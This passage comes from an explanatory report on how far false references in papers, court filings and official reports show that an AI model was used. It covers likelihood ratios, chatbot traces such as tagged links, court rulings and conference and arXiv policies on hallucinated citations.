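People can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing evidence because it leaves a lot of doubt. In the example, an unmatched title raises the probability from 0.1% to 11%, which is a good reason to look up the reference but not to accuse anyone.

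The Forensic Science Regulator recommends that experts' reports include a standard warning against the fallacy. *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of research, found that how best to explain likelihood ratios to people without statistical training is still an open question.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 603 untraceable references probably include some that AI models generated, especially in 2025, so treating them all as ordinary errors makes the ratio too low. If models generated a third of them, the ratio would be about 2,750.

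The rate at which the author's model invents works matters much more. The table varies only this rate in the example. The first three rows use results from Xu and colleagues, and the last uses the rate of non-existent works in the physics literature reviews discussed earlier.

| Share of the model's references that are to non-existent works | Likelihood ratio | Probability if 1 in 1,000 references come from a model | Probability if 1 in 100 do |
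|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (Hunyuan, the worst of 13 models) | 3,460 | 78% | 97% |
| 50% (all 13 models together) | 1,835 | 65% | 95% |
| 14% (DeepSeek, the best of them) | 520 | 34% | 84% |
| 3% (models writing physics reviews) | 110 | 10% | 53% |

So as models improve, a non-existent reference becomes weaker evidence that an author used one, unless more authors start taking references from them unchecked.

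The figures of 65% and 95% are too high for an average paper in Xu's collection, though they might suit one that was already under suspicion for other reasons. At the example's lower prior, 1 in 1,000 references in the collection would have come unchecked from models. If those models invented half of their references, they would have added about 1,100 non-existent ones. At the higher prior of 1 in 100, they would have added about 11,000. The researchers found only 603 from all causes, so authors at these conferences must have taken fewer references from models, used more accurate models, or removed most of the false references before publication.

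For an ordinary recent paper, a better starting point is the previous section's estimate that roughly 45% to 90% of cases are above the old rate. It comes from counting errors, so it doesn't require a guess about how many authors use models. It already takes into account that the reference is false, so multiplying those odds by 1,835 would count that fact twice.

The figure of 1,835 also overstates how precisely the ratio is known. Xu and colleagues asked models for fixed numbers of references on broad topics, whereas an author usually wants support for a particular claim. They warn that their rates may not reflect real use. The Forensic Science Regulator considers a ratio above 1,000 unlikely for any single observation without relevant, high-quality data. When data are limited, it advises experts to give only the order of magnitude. For a confirmed non-existent reference, the evidence allows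 little more precision than "between a hundred and a few thousand".

Another weakness is that the alternative explanation, "It came from somewhere else", is too broad. It includes every reference that an author carefully took from a database or from the article itself, and few of those are false. The Forensic Science Regulator notes that such a catch-all alternative tends to maximise the ratio. If the author says that they copied the entry from an obscure preprint without checking it, the right comparison is with other entries copied that way. If 1 in 100 of those were false, the ratio would fall from 1,835 to about 50.

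### Choosing the prior

The prior should reflect what was known about the document before the error was found, such as its date and field. The number of authors may also matter, since Zhao and colleagues found substantially higher rates of non-existent references in papers with one author or a small team. This might mean that such authors use AI more, or only that fewer people check the reference list. A group average is still a crude guide to one person, and most solo authors have no false references.

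The lack of an AI disclosure is little evidence that the author didn't use AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers, of which only 76 included a disclosure that AI writing tools were used. Among papers suspected of involving such tools, about one in 40 included one. If 39 out of 40 users don't disclose, a user is almost as likely as a non-user to have no disclosure, with a ratio of about 0.98.

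### Why several errors can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the ratios for two errors works only if the errors are independent, which means that under each explanation, one error doesn't make another more likely. If one non-existent reference has a ratio of 1,835, two independent ones have a ratio of 1,835 × 1,835, or about 3.4 million.

Courts have seen what happens when experts ignore this. The Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy's *Statistics and probability for advocates* (2019) describes the case of Sally Clark, a British solicitor whom a jury convicted in 1999 of murdering two of her sons. An expert witness took the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million. But a genetic or environmental cause could have affected both children. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 2003, after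 it emerged that the defence had never seen medical reports suggesting a natural death. (The guide gives the first figure as 8,453, but the number whose square is 73 million is 8,543, so someone seems to have swapped two digits.)

False references in the same paper aren't independent either, because they often share a cause. Once an author is known to have one, how strongly another points to AI use depends on how much more probable it is if the first came from a model than if it didn't. Suppose that among authors with one false reference, 30% of those who took it from a model have another, compared with 10% of those who didn't. Finding another would then triple the odds that the first came from a model. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the two groups separately. Xu and colleagues think that papers with several invalid references may be more likely to reflect AI use,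 because a model can produce a whole batch from one prompt. They add that they can't attribute any individual case to AI without direct evidence.

Authors vary widely in how carefully they check their references, so a calculation that treats them all as equally careful will make a cluster of errors look far too suspicious. Allowing for differences between people changed the result enormously in the case of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk. A court gave her a life sentence in 2003, after an expert put the chance that so many deaths and resuscitations would coincide with her shifts at 1 in 324 million. Statisticians who allowed for natural variation calculated a chance of 1 in 26, as the Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy explain. An appeals court acquitted her in 2010.

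Errors within one reference overlap even more. If the cited work doesn't exist, its page range can't be right and its DOI can't lead to it, so a dead DOI adds almost no evidence once the title is known to be false. Counting the title, pages and DOI as three separate pieces of evidence repeats a mistake the prosecution made in a Los Angeles robbery trial in the 1960s. It multiplied the frequencies of six characteristics, including "man with moustache" and "black man with beard", to get a probability of 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court pointed out that these two categories overlap, since many men with beards also have moustaches.

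### Four claims that people confuse

Forensic scientists treat where a trace came from and what somebody did as separate questions. A suspect may be the source of DNA without having carried out the alleged attack. Jackson and Biedermann (2019), in *“Source” or “activity”*, warn that the impressive figures for DNA matches can mislead courts that accept them uncritically. Guilt is a further question because it can depend on intent. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts not to try to settle criminal liability or questions such as dishonesty and recklessness.

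A false reference raises similar questions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Why a false reference doesn't establish it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A model generated this reference | People and ordinary software also cause false references | A chat log, or a search for older copies of the entry |
| A model wrote the text | The author may have used a model only to find or format sources | Leftover chatbot phrases, saved drafts |
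| This person used the model | A co-author may have added the reference, or someone may have copied it from another paper | Version history, a record of who wrote each part |
| This person knew that the reference was false | Many authors don't check | Messages or chats in which they discussed the problem |

Whether a model wrote a document's text is a separate question from whether a model invented one of its references. Bienz and colleagues describe a researcher who runs a valid experiment, writes notes on it, has a model turn them into prose and checks the result. A model wrote that text, but every reference in it could be correct. Another researcher could write every sentence themselves and paste in a false reference from a chatbot.

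When a paper has several authors, it is also uncertain which of them used a model. Suppose there is a 95% chance that one of five authors took a reference from a model, and nothing indicates which. Each author then has a 19% chance of being the one who did. Better information about who compiled the reference list would change that figure, but being named on the paper is weak evidence of having used the model. Bienz and colleagues point out that false references can damage the reputations of co-authors who didn't know the paper included generated material.

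If the author copied the reference, a model may have made it without the author using one. It is therefore worth searching for earlier copies before calculating a ratio. In one 2025 paper, Bienz and colleagues found a reference to an article that was not at the cited location. A document with the same title was on ResearchGate, where researchers can upload papers without review. It had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same profile later added 40 similar papers. The document looks machine-made, but the reference alone can't show whether the citing author found it there, knew the uploader, or helped produce it.

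The claim that an author "used AI" may be true but uninformative. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 75 of the 86 researchers who answered the question (87%) used AI tools in their research, and 74 of those 75 used them to polish text. For such researchers, some use of AI is likely even before anyone checks the reference list. Far fewer, 13 of the 75, said they cited papers suggested by AI without reading them. That behaviour is much closer to what a false reference suggests, although people probably under-report it.

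It is hardest to show that an author knew a reference was false. A reader can discover an invented reference in minutes, so an author who wanted to deceive would often be safer citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim. A false reference usually fits carelessness at least as well as dishonesty.

### A sound reference list doesn't rule out AI

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes articles by participants in the organisation's programmes that an AI detector had flagged. The staff expected many invented sources but found them in only 7% of the articles. If 93% of AI-written articles and all human-written ones have no invented sources, a reference list without any is 0.93 times as likely in an AI-written article as in a human-written one. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of AI writing would lower that estimate only to 48% after seeing such a list.

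A sound reference list is even weaker evidence against AI use when an author may have used AI in other ways. Someone who has a model write the prose and adds the references by hand will produce a sound list, and so will someone who checks every reference a model suggests.

Quotation errors may not be much more revealing, because people make them too. Wiki Education found that more than two thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, because they cited real, relevant-looking sources for statements the sources didn't contain. But if people make major errors in 8% of quotations, as in the medical studies discussed earlier, an article with 14 quotations has a 69% chance of containing at least one. This calculation treats the errors as independent, which they probably aren't, and medical papers aren't Wikipedia articles. Still, the two-thirds figure needs a comparison with human-written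 articles checked in the same way.

### Traces that a chatbot leaves behind

Some documents contain direct traces of AI use, which are much better evidence than errors. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ* explains that ChatGPT adds the tag utm_source=chatgpt.com to its links so that website owners can see how many visitors it sends them. If an author opens such a link and copies the address from the browser, the tag is usually copied too.

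Bienz and colleagues searched Google Scholar and found nearly 17,000 articles containing tagged links. The count is approximate, and some of these articles probably contain the tag because they discuss it, not because anyone used ChatGPT to find sources.

A tagged link is strong evidence that somebody got that address from ChatGPT. But the writer may have used ChatGPT only as a search engine and then read the source, or a colleague might have sent the link. The tag doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the rest of the reference, let alone the text. It is also weak evidence about whether other references in the list are false, because ChatGPT's links often lead to real pages. Bienz and colleagues found one tagged link in their sample, and it was attached to a real work.

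A missing tag is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Authors can delete it, and many references have no web address. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Updates To Improve Tracking In Analytics With More UTM Parameters* (2025) reports that until June 2025, ChatGPT didn't add the tag to links in its "More" section.

Leftover text from a chatbot is stronger evidence of who or what wrote a passage. Retraction Watch's *Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting* (2023) describes papers containing the stray words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button at the time. Guillaume Cabanac had reported more than 30 such papers. *Academ-AI* (2024), a catalogue of undisclosed AI use in academic publishing, includes papers found by searching for phrases such as "as an AI language model" and "certainly, here are".

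ChatGPT's search feature can also leave short codes in text. According to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*, text copied from ChatGPT since February 2025 sometimes includes codes that combine the words "turn" and "search" with numbers. A person would have little reason to type one, except in an article about chatbots.

Such debris shows that somebody pasted a chatbot's output into the document, at least near that point. It doesn't show which author did so or whether the rest of the text came from the same place. As with tags, an author who proofreads will remove the debris. An article may also quote one of these phrases for a good reason, so *Academ-AI* examined every search result by hand. Stylistic habits, such as frequent use of "moreover", are much weaker signs. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns that the features it lists also appear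 in text written by people, because models learned from human writing.

### Trying to make the model repeat the error

Someone who suspects a particular chatbot may ask it for sources on the same topic to see whether it gives the same false reference. If it doesn't, that is almost no evidence in the author's favour, because models tend to give different false references from one run to the next.

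The tester usually doesn't know the author's prompt, and the company may have changed or withdrawn the model since. Bienz and colleagues failed to get ChatGPT 5 to invent a whole reference, but their result doesn't rule out invented references from older models.

A close match is more informative, especially if it includes an odd name and the same wrong page numbers. But there are several ways to get one by accident:

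- A prompt that contains part of the false title may lead the model to complete it.
- A chatbot with web search may find the disputed document and copy its reference.
- A newer model may have learned the reference from the disputed document during training.
- After hundreds of attempts, some resemblance is likely, particularly if the title is generic.

A fair test would require a model trained before the document appeared, with search switched off, and a report of every attempt, including the failures. It would also include attempts to regenerate false references from before 2022. If the model often closely reproduced those too, a match with the disputed reference would be weak evidence of AI use.

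### Records of how the author worked

Many word processors and online editors save earlier versions of a document, which may show when a reference first appeared and under whose account. This history is especially useful when a reference was correct in an early draft and changed later. If 30 references changed at the same moment as the prose, a polishing tool is a likely cause.

A list pasted from a chatbot can look identical to one pasted from a colleague's email, and several people may share an account. Some authors write in one program and paste the finished text into another, which leaves no useful edit history.

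Reference managers often record when the user added each entry, and may also store the web page it came from or a copy of the article. An entry saved in 2019 rules out ChatGPT as its source, and a stored copy of the article shows that the work exists. But someone could also save a chatbot's false reference, so an entry proves nothing by itself. Dates can also mislead, because moving a library to a new program may give every entry a new date.

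In a BibTeX reference file, the label on an entry may suggest where the entry came from. For example, labels on entries exported from the computer science database DBLP start with "DBLP". A language model can imitate that format, so the entry must still be compared with the database.

A chat log is often the best evidence, because it can contain both the request and the false reference. It can show whether the author asked for sources or only for a change of format. It may also show that the author saw the chatbot's warning that it couldn't verify a reference and used the reference anyway. But an author who supplies the log can choose which chats to include, and may have deleted others or used a second account. A log without the reference therefore doesn't prove that no model supplied it.

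Finally, the author can explain how they found the source and what they read. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a procedure based on this. When an AI detector flags a participant's text, staff treat the flag as a reason to look closer, not as proof. They ask the participant to quote the source passage behind each claim, and allow the text if the participant can.

This check shows whether a source supports a claim, which matters most to Wikipedia's readers, but not whether AI was involved. It would miss authors who used a chatbot and then read everything, and it would flag someone who copied a reference from another paper years before ChatGPT.

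An author's account is more convincing when it includes details others can check, such as the search terms, the faulty database record or the name of the colleague who sent the entry. A bare denial is weak evidence, since most people who use AI writing tools don't disclose it even when nobody is accusing them. An admission is usually stronger evidence, but it also needs checking, because an author who deliberately invented a source has good reason to blame a chatbot. Carelessness is normally a less serious charge than fabrication.

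## How have courts and public bodies reasoned from false citations to AI use?

Judges often infer AI use from a citation to a case that doesn't exist, though they rarely explain the inference. They can usually avoid deciding whether AI was used, because lawyers have to check their citations either way. The source of a false citation matters mainly when a court has to decide whether someone lied.

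### Five missing cases in *Ayinde v Haringey*

In 2024 Frederick Ayinde took the London Borough of Haringey to court for failing to house him. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that don't exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had a real High Court case number from 2020 that belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates.

Haringey's lawyers asked for copies of the five cases in February 2025 and received none. At a hearing in April, Forey said she kept copies of cases in a box, along with a list of what each had decided, and had dragged *El Gendi* from that list into the document. In *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey*, the judge (Ritchie, 2025) rejected this account because Forey could not have photocopied a case that doesn't exist.

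Haringey's barrister suggested that Forey had used AI. Ritchie declined to decide whether she had, because Forey had not given evidence under oath or faced cross-examination. He found only that she had taken the cases from an unknown source, "not caring whether they existed or not". He ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each.

In June two senior judges considered whether to take further action. By then Forey had denied in a formal witness statement that she used AI for legal research. Their judgment, *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), notes that the disputed document has a rather formulaic style and uses the American spelling "emphasized", whereas Forey used the English spelling in her letters. Spelling is poor evidence because a spell-checker or a transcriber can change it. A transcriber seems to have done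 so here, since Ritchie's judgment quotes the same sentence with "emphasised".

The judges thought Forey had either deliberately included false citations or used generative AI and then lied about it. Either would be contempt of court, so they didn't have to decide which she had done.

Forey raised another possibility in her second statement, that she might have relied on the AI-generated summaries that appear with ordinary search results without realising what they were. In that case she would have used AI and honestly denied it. This matters because putting false material before a court is contempt only if the person knows that it is false or doesn't honestly believe it. She could also have copied the cases from a document that somebody else had written with AI.

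The judges dismissed the explanation that the cases came from search summaries because Forey's lawyers had offered no evidence for it and had not directly argued it. Her solicitors had searched the internet for the five cases and found only Ritchie's judgment and reports about it. This makes it less likely that she copied them from a public website, but it is only weak evidence against a search summary, which a search engine can generate for a single query without leaving a page for anyone to find later. Forey's own list would have been the best evidence, but she said that she had deleted it on a senior colleague's advice, less than three weeks after the first hearing.

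The judges referred Forey to her regulator but didn't start contempt proceedings, partly because such proceedings are badly suited to settling disputed facts.

A later case makes the search explanation easier to believe. In November 2026 a blog post, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), quoted a *Guardian* report that a senior prosecutor had relied on a made-up case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's own explanation "unsatisfactory".

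### A real article with the wrong title and authors

*Concord v. Anthropic* is a lawsuit by music publishers against Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. At a hearing in 2025, the publishers' lawyer accused one of Anthropic's data scientists, Olivia Chen, of citing an academic article that AI had invented. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* reports that a lawyer for Anthropic looked up Chen's declaration on the spot. He thought the study might be real and only the authors' names wrong, which would make the mistake a mere citation error.

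ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s attorney from Latham* (2025) prints the disputed footnote, and Fortune (2025) reports which details were right.

| Field | What the footnote gave | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel | No |
| Title | A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data | No |
| Journal | *American Statistician* | Yes |
| Year | 2024 | Yes |
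| Volume and pages | 78, 437–449 | Yes |
| Link | An address on the publisher's website | Yes |

Ivana Dukanovic, another of Anthropic's lawyers, explained the error in a declaration quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Colleagues at her law firm had found the article to further support Chen's testimony. Dukanovic then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual check missed these errors, as well as a change Claude had made to the title of another source.

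The article was real, but a language model had produced false details about it. The publishers guessed correctly that a model was responsible, but they also thought the article didn't exist. Anthropic's lawyer, who correctly said the article was real, wrongly assumed that the problem was therefore an ordinary citation error.

Dukanovic had an interest in making the mistake look small, but the footnote supports the explanation. A model that invents an article from memory is very unlikely to give it the volume, page range and link of a real article on a suitable subject. The correct details suggest that a person or program started from the real article. They don't show that the error arose during formatting, because a model that had found the article by searching could have made the same mistake.

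In *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers object to the phrase "an honest citation mistake" and stress that nobody disputes that Claude generated the false information. Anthropic's explanation changed what the court thought had happened, but according to Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert's Declaration*, the judge still struck out part of Chen's declaration.

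### American rulings in 2026

In May 2026 the US Justice Department argued that a federal court in Michigan had no power to review an immigration detainee's bond. Its brief cited a 2018 appeal decision, *Taylor v. Hott*. Judge Hala Jarbou looked up the cited page and found a different case, about commercial arbitration, which UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* names as *Atkins v. CGI Technologies & Solutions*. She could find no federal case with the name *Taylor v. Hott* or with the words the brief had quoted from it. The July 2026 order, quoted in Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026), concludes that the citation was "likely produced by generative artificial intelligence".

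Jarbou's searches are good evidence that the case doesn't exist, since federal appeal decisions are easy to search. The quoted passages don't include a reason for inferring AI use, but "likely" seems right. A typing error could produce the wrong page number, but not a case name and a quotation that appear nowhere else. A government lawyer could have invented both, but would have risked a lot for little gain, because the judge could discover the invention just by looking up the page.

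The order in *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (Jarbou, 2025) refers to an earlier opinion that described "error-filled citations" as a "hallmark" of AI content. Such citations may be typical of AI-written filings, but inferring AI use from them alone would be the same kind of mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy.

Another Michigan judge, Elizabeth Stafford, made a similar inference in a 2025 case between two people without lawyers. One cited a Nevada case whose docket number belonged to a different lawsuit, in which nobody had filed anything on the date given. Stafford wrote that the false citations were "presumably" a product of AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *I've Seen Fake Cites on Both Sides Now* (2025).

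Ritchie had much the same evidence in *Ayinde*, including a real case number attached to the wrong case, and made no finding about AI. But the barrister before him offered another explanation, and a finding of AI use would have meant that she had misled him. Jarbou imposed no sanction, so little depended on the word "likely".

In other American cases, the lawyers admitted using AI, so the courts didn't have to infer it. Page-Gourley (2026) describes *Barber v. Morawa*, the first published Michigan appeal decision on the subject, in which a lawyer had cited made-up authority in three motions and briefs. The lawyer blamed AI in a correction, but had also used AI to prepare that correction, which attributed quotations to cases that didn't contain them.

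In September 2026 New Mexico's Supreme Court fined the lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief that described testimony from witnesses who didn't exist, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Aarons, who was appealing a client's murder conviction, had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and asked for a summary.

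Admissions like these make it more reasonable to suspect AI in the next case. But they can't show how often that suspicion is wrong, because they come only from lawyers who did use AI.

### Why the source often doesn't matter

The Michigan court sanctioned the lawyer in *Barber* for breaking the duty of reasonable inquiry, which requires lawyers to look into what they file before they sign it. A lawyer who copied a false case from an old brief would break the same duty. In England, Sharp says that false citations probably breach professional rules whether they come from unchecked AI "or otherwise", and that a lawyer who relies on AI research is in the same position as one who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a 2026 American state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited",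 a duty that applies however an error arose.

The English judges heard another case together with *Ayinde*. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing a Qatari bank for £89.4 million, and he and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, had filed statements full of false citations. A court assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 were to cases that don't exist. Al-Haroun said he had used AI tools and other online sources for the research, and Hussain admitted relying on his client's work without checking it. The judges accepted that neither man had meant to mislead, but still referred Hussain to his regulator.

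Mrs Justice Dias, who first noticed the problem, had written that such citations could on their face have only two explanations, a conscious attempt to mislead or a failure to check. These alternatives are better than the pair in Forey's case because they concern what the lawyer knew and did, not what produced the citation. They therefore apply whether the citation came from a chatbot, a search summary, a colleague's list or a faulty memory.

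A court can also act when someone denies using AI. In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), a former solicitor appealing against being struck off cited 25 non-existent cases. He denied using AI but accepted that he had not checked the citations. The judge threw out the appeal, noting that Bandla had neither withdrawn nor explained the false cases, although his opponents had told him about them well before the hearing.

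### When courts need to know

The source of a false citation matters more when a court is considering a serious penalty. Contempt requires more than carelessness, so judges have to ask what the person believed. In *Al-Haroun*, one of the invented decisions the lawyers sent to Dias named her as the judge. Judges Sharp and Johnson reasoned that a deliberate attempt to deceive her in that way "was always going to fail", which supported Hussain's claim that he hadn't known the decisions were invented.

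A finding of negligence can depend on where the false citations came from. Ritchie was sure that Forey's conduct was improper and unreasonable, but less sure that it was negligent, because that depended on whether she had taken the text from AI and failed to check it.

Courts also care whether a lawyer explains the error honestly. Vaquill, a legal data company, describes two American appeal decisions from 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. She had named several research tools as sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the errors. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed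 their AI use and apologised when they corrected their brief.

Deliberately putting a false case before a court can be a crime, so lawyers who have cited one have a good reason to admit AI use, and perhaps even to claim it falsely.

### Human explanations

People sometimes invent cases for a court. Sharp mentions an English barrister who went to prison for 12 months after deliberately having someone else put a fake authority before a court. The Bar's regulator ruled on the case in 2008, so no chatbot was involved.

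No court in the more recent cases above accepted that a person had invented or misremembered an authority. The closest case is *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), in which two people without a lawyer gave the High Court a summary of a non-existent appeal decision. They said it came from their "extensive legal network". The judge thought the style suggested a lawyer who knew the relevant European law but whose first language wasn't English. He reluctantly decided not to pursue contempt, because no judge was likely to be sure that the two had known the summary was false.

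That is also an inference from style, and it is no more reliable than inferring AI use from the word "emphasized". Language models can write in imperfect English, and the supposed lawyer may have used one. An appendix to the *Ayinde* judgment includes both *Olsen* and *Bandla* among cases that it introduces as involving AI-generated material. But the former solicitor in *Bandla* had denied using AI, and the appendix's account of *Olsen* doesn't mention AI. The judges had weighed Forey's explanations carefully, but they seem to have assumed that AI was used in these two cases.

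Suspicions that prove unfounded are also less likely to appear in a judgment. If an opponent questions a citation and the lawyer produces the case, the judge has no reason to mention the challenge.

### What Charlotin's database counts

*AI Hallucination Cases* is Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions that deal with false material from AI. Charlotin, a French researcher, started it in 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

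Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found "(or implied)" that someone relied on hallucinated material, and discussed AI in more than a passing reference. He also includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and he calls this a judgement call. The database therefore mixes admissions and findings of AI use with guesses.

The AI tool column gives some idea of the proportions. It contains either a tool's name or the label "Unidentified" or "Implied". The 2023 Australian appeal *Nash v Director of Public Prosecutions* is labelled "Implied". The court called the man's authorities fictitious and said he might have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. In October 2026, Vaquill counted the labels for American cases involving lawyers.

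| Entry for the AI tool | US cases involving lawyers | Share of 587 |
|---|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 | 55% |
| "Unidentified" | 145 | 25% |
| A named tool | 117 | 20% |

The other four entries have no clear label. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found a named tool in 34 of 114 such cases (30%). If the two counts are comparable, the database has grown mainly through cases in which nobody established which tool the lawyer used.

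Most "implied" entries are probably correct. But it would be circular to cite the database as evidence that false citations come from AI, because it includes a case only if somebody has already connected it with AI. Charlotin says he doesn't track false citations more generally. The database would omit a false citation that a judge blamed on carelessness without mentioning AI.

The database also can't show how common the problem is. A case enters it only if an opponent or a judge notices the false citation, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. In July 2025, he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than the 206 he had found (MPR News, 2025). The United States accounts for about two thirds of the entries, partly because its court records are easier to search. Still, even 2,334 cases are very few compared with all the lawsuits filed, and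 Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted. This doesn't show that they make more errors than lawyers who use AI, since nobody knows how many filings either group prepares with it.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the fourth-quarter figure covers less than two months, and he may not yet have found all the recent decisions. Judges may also have stopped writing about the error because it no longer surprises them.

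In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) is more explicit about the uncertainty. His 100 entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that listing a case doesn't establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly.

### Two government reports

Outside court, journalists and academics have inferred AI use from false citations in official reports. Two examples from 2025 show how much the type of evidence matters.

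The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist. One was a book that the report attributed to a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge suspected AI from these errors alone. In October Deloitte issued a corrected report, which disclosed that the firm had used a version of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000.

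Rudge's suspicion was well founded, because he knew the field well enough to tell that such a book would be hard to overlook. Deloitte confirmed that its staff had used a language model on the report but didn't say which errors the model had produced. Even in this case, attributing particular errors to the model remains an inference, though a strong one.

The other report came from the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, a US government body led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that several studies cited in the report didn't seem to exist. The report listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author on a paper about anxiety in teenagers, but she said she had not written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and published a corrected version.

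Until then, the evidence had been the same kind as Rudge's. Then *The Washington Post* found that some of the web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's chatbots attach to their sources. This direct trace made AI use very hard to deny, even without an admission from the government. But like any tagged link, it showed only where those particular references had come from.

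## How do publishers, conferences and universities decide such cases?

Most conferences and publishers hold authors responsible for a false reference whatever produced it. Some also punish authors for prohibited uses of AI, which requires evidence that they used it. The rules differ so much that the same false reference may get a paper rejected at one venue but lead only to a correction at another.

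### Rejecting the paper whatever the cause

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language technology, has the plainest rule. After accepting papers for its 2026 conference, the organisers ran the final versions through checking software and looked up every flagged reference by hand. ACL rejected every paper that cited works that don't exist, more than 100 in all. It said that these references violate its ethics policy "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". It considers it as unacceptable to let a model generate false citations as to fabricate them, so it makes no allowance for carelessness.

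The ACL executive later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process. Papers that had already passed peer review would therefore have to pass it again, even if they needed only one reference corrected.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference, similarly treats a substantial falsehood produced by a language model as a violation by the authors. Its wording fits this rule less well, because the policy relies on a code of ethics that forbids researchers to "deliberately" make false claims, and the authors may not have known about the falsehood.

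ICLR also requires authors to disclose any use of a language model. In November 2025, it announced that it would reject papers with extensive, undisclosed use of models (ICLR, 2025). It used AI-text detectors only to choose which papers to examine, and took action only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as a false reference, which could also be an offence in itself.

### From 700,000 references to 647 rejections

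Published figures cover ICLR's 2026 audit from the first flag to the final decision, but they come from several sources and may not describe exactly the same stages. GPTZero did the screening. Its co-founder Alex Cui gave Naddaf and Quill the first two figures below, and the conference's chairs gave them the third. The chairs wouldn't say how many papers they had rejected for false references, but Li and colleagues later collected 647 of these submissions to test CiteTracer.

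| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| References screened | More than 700,000 | |
| References flagged for hand checking | 9,000 | 1.3% of those screened |
| Submissions with a flagged reference | About 1,000 | 5% of 19,525 submissions |
| Rejected submissions in the collected set | 647 | 3.3% of submissions |
| False references in that set | 807 | 9% of those flagged |

ICLR (2026) acknowledges that the software had a significant false positive rate. For example, it flagged real works whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who each oversee the reviews of several papers, checked the flags, and the programme chairs then rechecked them all. At least three people looked at each paper.

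A single false reference seems to have been enough for rejection. The collection contains 807 references from 647 papers, so at least 487 of the papers have only one reference in it, though the collection may not include every false reference in each paper.

Having three people check each flagged reference protects authors less if the checkers all search the same databases, as they probably would. Suppose that about 8,200 of the flagged references were to real works, and that each checker would mistake 5% of these for false. One checker would make 410 mistakes. If three checkers made mistakes independently, all three would be wrong about only one reference. But if 1% of the real works were theses or reports that none of them could find, all three would wrongly judge the same 82 references to be false.

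These percentages are invented, but an appeal can correct mistakes of this kind. An author who has the missing thesis can send a copy, but replying that the false entry came from a colleague doesn't show that the work exists. ICLR created its appeal channel for wrongly flagged papers, so that explanation would probably not help. The chairs don't report in their retrospective how many authors appealed or how many succeeded, so the audit's final error rate is unknown.

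### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to 404 Media, the penalty applies if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". Dietterich's examples were hallucinated references, a chatbot's leftover remarks to the user, and an instruction to fill in a table with real numbers.

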